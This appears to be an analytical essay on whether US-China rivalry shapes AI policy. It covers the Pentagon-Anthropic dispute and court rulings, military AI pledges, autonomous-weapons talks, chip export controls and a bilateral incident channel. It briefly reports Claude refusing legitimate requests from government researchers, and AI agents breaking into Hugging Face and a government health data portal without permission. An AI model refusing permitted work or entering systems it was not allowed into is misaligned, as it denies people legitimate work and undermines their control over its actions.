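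In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public two days before its shares were due to start trading. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the previous month. Anthropic, by contrast, went public on a New York stock exchange while the Defense Department was calling it a danger to national security.

Broad powers don't guarantee that a government will get what it wants. Chinese or American officials who took over an AI company could lose the engineers and investors who made it valuable. It is hard to know how often Chinese AI companies resist their government, because a company that agreed, delayed or refused might leave no public trace, whereas a refusal in the United States can end up in a published court record.

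### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic shows how several of these American powers work. In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control.

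Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the Department of War switch suppliers. The department answered that private companies should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

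The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

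Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Yet the next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

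The designation threatened Anthropic with losing much more than its government contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Such a threat could pressure a company to change its terms, but it is a strange way to acquire AI, because carrying it out leaves the armed forces without the product.

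The government still used and sought Anthropic's models. The Defense Department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that officials were defending the designation in court while working out how to adopt Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws.

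### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

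Michael's memorandum justifying the designation called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic could disable during a war. By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model once the military had installed it. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off an installed model, or see what the military asked it.

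On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the department could exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

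That reading of "manipulate" is very broad, since every developer decides what its model will and won't do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a transport contractor would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without protection. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

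The government has a reasonable concern even without the broad definition. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an important supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander needs to know that software will work when lives depend on it. The appeals court pointed to a case in which Claude refused requests from researchers at a government agency. But the California record shows that this agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out.

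The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought officials were retaliating for criticism, while the appeals court thought they were responding because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Michael's email of 4 March supports the appeals court, because he was apparently ready to sign if the wording was right. But it also makes it hard to believe he thought Anthropic was too dangerous to work with.

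On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

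The request was still pending in late November, so both rulings remained in force going into December. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and order contractors to stop using it in their work for the department. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation and the measures other agencies took alongside it. Contractors have to remove Claude only if the department tells them to in writing.

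### Whether foreign rivals were the reason

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned a foreign rival when they announced the ban. Trump wrote that Anthropic was endangering troops by trying to make the military obey its terms of service. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Both also attacked its politics, which Trump called "radical left" and Hegseth called "Silicon Valley ideology".

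Michael gave much the same explanation on CNBC on 20 November, saying Anthropic was a risk because its terms did not let the department use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. RedState, a conservative site unlikely to favour Anthropic, reports that the company does permit weapons development. Whichever is right, Michael was complaining about an American company's terms rather than about China.

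War played a part. The appeals court accepted that the department had needed to act urgently because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. But Iran is much weaker than the United States, so this was not the great-power pressure that the strong claim is about.

The argument from international competition came from Anthropic's supporters. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials told the court that the company's position strengthened America's lead in AI. Government lawyers can also use supply-chain law against foreign rivals. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek, for which competition with China is a much more obvious motive.

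The public evidence fits a domestic struggle over who decides how the armed forces use AI better than it fits a race with China. Officials may have had a rival in mind without naming one, and the January order, which applied to every AI supplier, may have reflected a wish to adopt AI faster than China. But if fear of China had driven the decision about Anthropic, the department would have had good reason to keep a model that Hegseth admired and accept two limits on its use. A realist could plausibly answer that the department had other suppliers, and that giving one company a veto would have encouraged the rest to ask for the same. However, a government without any foreign rival would also want to control its own armed forces.

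### Plans for a state project

Some people think governments will have to take a much larger role. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thinks no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government rather than literal nationalisation. The companies would be tied to the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are.

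The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI also relied on companies. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

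In the original Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants, but companies ran many of them under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government could direct the work closely because it was the only customer and owned what the companies made. AI companies today, by contrast, own their models and have millions of other customers.

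Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the United States will probably tighten its control of AI companies through rules, contracts and oversight, without taking them over. This approach gives the government much of the control it wants while private investors keep paying for chips and salaries. It also keeps suppliers competing, so officials have an alternative when one refuses them. For example, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

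Governments' preference for contracts is strongest while several companies have similar models and none has superintelligence. If one company were far ahead and refused to cooperate, the government could not get a comparable model from another. If officials believed that the company's next model would give a decisive strategic advantage, they would also be less willing to leave it in private hands, however much compensation they had to pay.

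### Whether company promises bind a government

Companies that object to military uses of AI have often changed their minds or lost the work to someone else. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google also promised that year not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024.

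A government is more likely to get the AI it wants when more companies can supply it. Suppose five companies could meet a military request and each has an independent 60% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 8%, compared with 60% if only one company had a good enough model. Actual refusals would not be independent, because engineers at different companies share many views. For example, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a company that has watched the government punish a competitor may be more likely to agree.

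Even a limit that the government accepts in a contract can be hard to enforce. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds close to what Anthropic wanted. How much such a clause restricts the government depends on its wording. A clause that forbids only illegal surveillance allows whatever Congress or a court later makes lawful. A stricter clause can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, which helped it in court but would also have prevented it from checking whether the department was complying.

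Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a stronger limit than a contract, because it works even when nobody from the company is watching. The government can respond by retraining the model if it has the weights, buying another model, or excluding the supplier, as the appeals court has now allowed. A law passed by Congress would be harder to avoid than a contract or a refusal, because it would apply to every supplier and to the government itself. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Until Congress passes such a law, a company can keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can still build them with another company's model.

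## How the United States and China have behaved over AI

A U.S. law could bar the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with any company's AI. Internationally, governments have agreed only to weaker commitments on military AI, and the United States and China have often agreed to different ones. Neither country has promised to stop developing AI once it reaches a certain level of capability.

| Promise | Who accepted it | What it commits them to | Conduct since |
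|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague call to action**, February 2023 | Both | General principles for military AI | Both have built more military AI |
| **US-led political declaration**, 2023 | The United States and almost 60 others, but not China | Testing, legal review, training, a way to switch systems off | American forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran |
| **Seoul blueprint**, September 2024 | The United States and about 60 others, but not China | Similar principles, and human control over nuclear use | The United States declined to sign the next summit's declaration |
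| **Biden–Xi statement**, November 2024 | Both | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | No known breach |
| **A Coruña declaration**, February 2026 | Neither | Principles for military AI | Neither is bound |
| **Shenzhen understanding**, November 2026 | Both, according to Bessent | Human involvement in major military actions | Too recent to judge |
| **UN conference in Geneva**, November 2026 | Both | Two more years of talks | No limit to breach |

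None of these promises comes with inspectors, so what outsiders know about conduct depends on leaks, official boasts and reporters.

### What the military promises bind

The countries that endorsed the American declaration, which has no legal force, have pledged to test military AI, check that it is lawful, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left this out.

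A country can keep promises this general while using AI heavily in a war. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and that it reportedly wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 100 officers would each have six minutes per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a truck is a missile launcher, but probably not to find out who is in the building beside it.

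China has also been building military AI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots. A parade doesn't show how autonomous these machines are, and China's armed forces publish less about their methods than America's do.

Both countries have moved away from the summits on responsible military AI. They both endorsed the call to action in The Hague in 2023, but China stayed out of the blueprint that about 60 countries accepted in Seoul the next year. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China both refused. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. But the United States already had the same rival when it signed the 2024 blueprint, and its president changed before it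 refused to sign in 2026.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement in Lima in November 2024 is the clearest of these promises. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, planning and target selection. It also required little change from the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required a human to take part in every critical step. Downs and his co-authors had this kind of undemanding agreement in mind when they doubted that compliance proves much.

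Outsiders cannot check whether the two countries are keeping the Lima promise, because the relevant software is inside their most secret systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to launch, and that automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. China's nuclear position fits that description better than America's. But a government that let a machine decide whether to launch would also endanger itself, so it has a selfish reason to keep the promise.

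### Two more years of talks in Geneva

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, met to review it. Most of them wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. But any of the 128 parties can block a decision, and after an all-night session they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations.

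Diplomats blamed Russia most, telling the Guardian that Russian delegates had deliberately wasted time while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposal. According to РБК-Україна, American and Russian delegates at an earlier meeting in Geneva spent about 15 hours editing a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

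China said it was willing to accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but doing so would require it to give up little. In earlier talks, Chinese diplomats had described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that kills, acts without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, strikes indiscriminately and learns in ways its makers didn't expect. Few militaries would want such a weapon. China could also expect Russia and the United States to block a binding treaty, so it was unlikely to be bound by one.

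Great-power rivalry does not explain some of the resistance to a binding agreement well. Bot Mutiny notes that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also preferred a non-binding agreement, and several of these countries are more worried about keeping up with their allies and selling weapons than about fighting China. A state can also want a weapon badly and still want a rule that covers its enemy too. Ukraine supported a new protocol during a war in which its drone operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one.

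### China as the reason for American policy

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan treats AI as a contest for global dominance and compares it to the space race. It proposes more than 90 measures, including cutting regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, selling American AI to allies and denying adversaries advanced chips.

Trump made the same argument in later orders. In November 2025 he set up the Genesis Mission, which gives AI researchers access to the national laboratories' computers and data, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies could not win if they had to follow fifty sets of rules.

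These documents show that officials used China to justify the policy, but not that China caused it. Technology companies had been asking for lighter regulation and faster permits anyway. The Genesis Mission is somewhat better evidence for the realists because it involves the government's own laboratories, but its stated purpose is scientific discovery, and it could be popular even without a rival.

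In September 2026, Trump repeatedly mentioned China when answering people who wanted an AI slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a report that he thought a smart president would be enough to rein in AI. After Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he opposed slowing down because he believed that the United States led by at least a year, perhaps two, and that a country in the lead should not open up its technology to the other side.

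His own estimate weakens his argument. If the American lead is 12 to 24 months, a six-month pause would still leave 6 to 18 months even if China did not slow down. The measured gap of about half a year would give him a better reason to worry. He might still want the largest lead he can get, as Mearsheimer would expect, or he might care more about the economic growth he compared to golden eggs.

The Trump administration has accepted some oversight as long as companies keep building. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that officials met AI companies in early December to carry out the voluntary accord of 29 September. The companies promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent board to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead, and said that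 many people expect AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution did. If he agrees with them, he must think AI has considerable strategic value.

### Selling chips to a rival

A government that believed this and wanted above all to beat China would be expected to keep its best chips at home. American policy has gone back and forth:

| Date | What the United States did | Effect on Chinese access |
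|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule | Looser, through other countries |
| July–August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again, for a 15% share of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
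| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, for a 25% share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The US administration approved the H200 chip eight months after it blocked the H20, and less than half a year after it published a plan to deny adversaries such chips. The H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the US government's measure of processing power.

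A realist can explain part of this by China's bargaining power. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons, and it restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that the November 2025 suspension followed trade talks with China. If Washington relaxed the rule to get minerals, it was trading one source of strength for another. This explains the suspension reasonably well, but it explains the H200 decision less well, because the government also took a share of the sales and Nvidia had lobbied hard for permission.

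Neither country's officials treated the H200 chip as decisive. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to Chinese efforts to develop their own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. A state racing to superintelligence would presumably buy the best chips available now, while one that expected a long contest might accept weaker chips to end its dependence on an American supplier.

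Export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently rent time on the same chips elsewhere, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of that capacity was for Chinese companies.

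The Biden administration had tried to control this trade with the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records that the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but kept the direct controls on China. Officials warned chip suppliers to watch for Chinese customers training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but did not restrict ordinary rentals for another 18 months.

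The rule of November 2026 goes much further, requiring suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip training site. A data centre that already rents such companies more than the limit has 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

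Chinese companies may still be able to work around the limit. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. The company would struggle to train a single large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could serve customers or run many copies of a finished model. The rule also exempts systems that recommend videos and products, which are a large part of ByteDance's business.

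Officials in the same administration disagreed about this rule. The Commerce Department's announcement attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of the split. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also preparing talks with China on AI safety. If officials facing the same rival disagree about whether to sell it chips, competition leaves them more choice than the strong claim allows.

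### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that China's government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, though China plainly competes in AI. He attributes the story of a race mostly to Americans, who often conflate these two claims. In his account, Chinese policy has been more concerned with using AI across the economy.

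China's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan fits his description. It calls for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. In April 2025, Xi led the Communist Party's top officials in a study session on AI, where he stressed practical uses and self-reliance and warned of unprecedented risks.

American companies still appeal to the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such appeals don't mean the rival is imaginary, though, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics can point to a fair amount of evidence that it is real.

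Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. The Chinese government also set a target in 2017 of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo said that China should attach importance to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". American readers have tended to choose the first translation.

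China is spending heavily on AI, but less than we would expect in a desperate race. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. The same month, Amazon said it planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on AI. The Chinese government had set up a national AI fund of about $8 billion that January. American controls on chips explain some of the difference, since they limit what Chinese companies can buy.

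On this evidence, China is competing hard to make and use good AI, and some of its companies would like to build superintelligence. It is much less clear that its leaders have decided to build it first. They could be hiding such a decision, or they could make one quickly, since the data centres used for other AI would also serve to build superintelligence. But American officials who assume that China's leaders have already decided could start the race to superintelligence that they fear.

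### The dialogue and the incident channel

US and Chinese government officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the American terms. According to Mint, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term "super intelligence", but the two governments will also need a shared definition of an incident.

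An incident might resemble some recent events. In July about 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent getting into foreign computers without permission would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

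A channel between the two governments is of little use if AI companies don't tell their own governments about serious incidents. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to make companies report them, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. They would also need technical staff to judge the reports.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. This would be more useful than a hotline alone, because it might prevent some accidents. But he warned against illusions and said the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

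Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released the new chip rule. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. China had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule that week, yet Xi went to the airport to greet Trump.

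Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI contains two different promises. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he says that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second promise could allow a drone to attack a single vehicle on its own. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that officials have not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

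AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. In early December, this meeting, the two leaders' fourth of the year, had not yet taken place. The chip dispute was an urgent subject for them to discuss there because their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Why warnings are easier than limits

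A warning that an AI agent has escaped helps both countries about equally, so neither has to worry much about relative gains. The sender keeps its models, chips and research teams. It also has a selfish reason to warn its rival, which might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

Governments accepted a similar rule in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border. Both were still building nuclear weapons, and the convention did not require them to stop. It also let each state decide whether to report an accident involving a weapon. A channel for reporting AI accidents could easily have the same gap, since a military accident would reveal the most about what a country has built.

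A channel may also fail when it is needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

Limits on development are harder to agree on, and the two countries have different reasons to refuse them. A freeze would leave China permanently behind, which helps to explain why its officials suspect a trap. The United States should like a freeze more, because it would preserve the American lead, but Trump has refused. Fear of China makes sense as his reason if he expects China to cheat, or if only American companies would slow down. Inspections could address cheating, and a mutual agreement could slow Chinese companies too, but he has asked for neither.

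Money is a simpler explanation. Both governments expect AI to raise growth, and companies in both countries would lose customers and investors under a limit. An incident channel costs these companies little. The talks also let both leaders tell worried citizens that they are doing something about the danger.

Even so, Chris McGuire, the former American official who thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, told a panel that the September results might be nearly all that is possible in the current relationship. If he is right, limits might be easier to discuss if the American lead were wider or the two countries were level. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks.

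### The four questions applied to AI

Both governments have made public commitments about how they will use AI or talk about it, but none to limit its development, so neither has broken a promise by building more capable AI. In 2023, for example, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm but set no limit on developing them.

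Neither the United States nor China has transformative AI yet, though companies in both countries are working towards it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the American government can't always direct the models that already exist. Both countries have moved quickly on autonomous weapons, and they have avoided restrictions by declining to sign agreements or by signing only general principles.

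Rivalry explains part of what the United States and China have done over AI, more clearly in Washington than in Beijing. American officials cite China as the reason for most of their actions, but they have also allowed chip sales to it, disagreed with one another about those sales and refused a slowdown that would have preserved their lead. Those choices look more like those of a government pulled between security, company profits and trade than those of one with no alternative. Chinese officials talk more about growth and self-reliance. Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, rivalry has affected it, because American controls have given it a stronger reason to want its own chips.

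Neither the United States nor China has stopped developing more capable AI, and neither is known to have given up an AI capability it wanted. The closest they have come to restraint is the pledge on nuclear weapons, which ruled out a use of AI that the United States had already rejected and China had little reason to want. Some American companies have chosen to slow down, against Trump's wishes.
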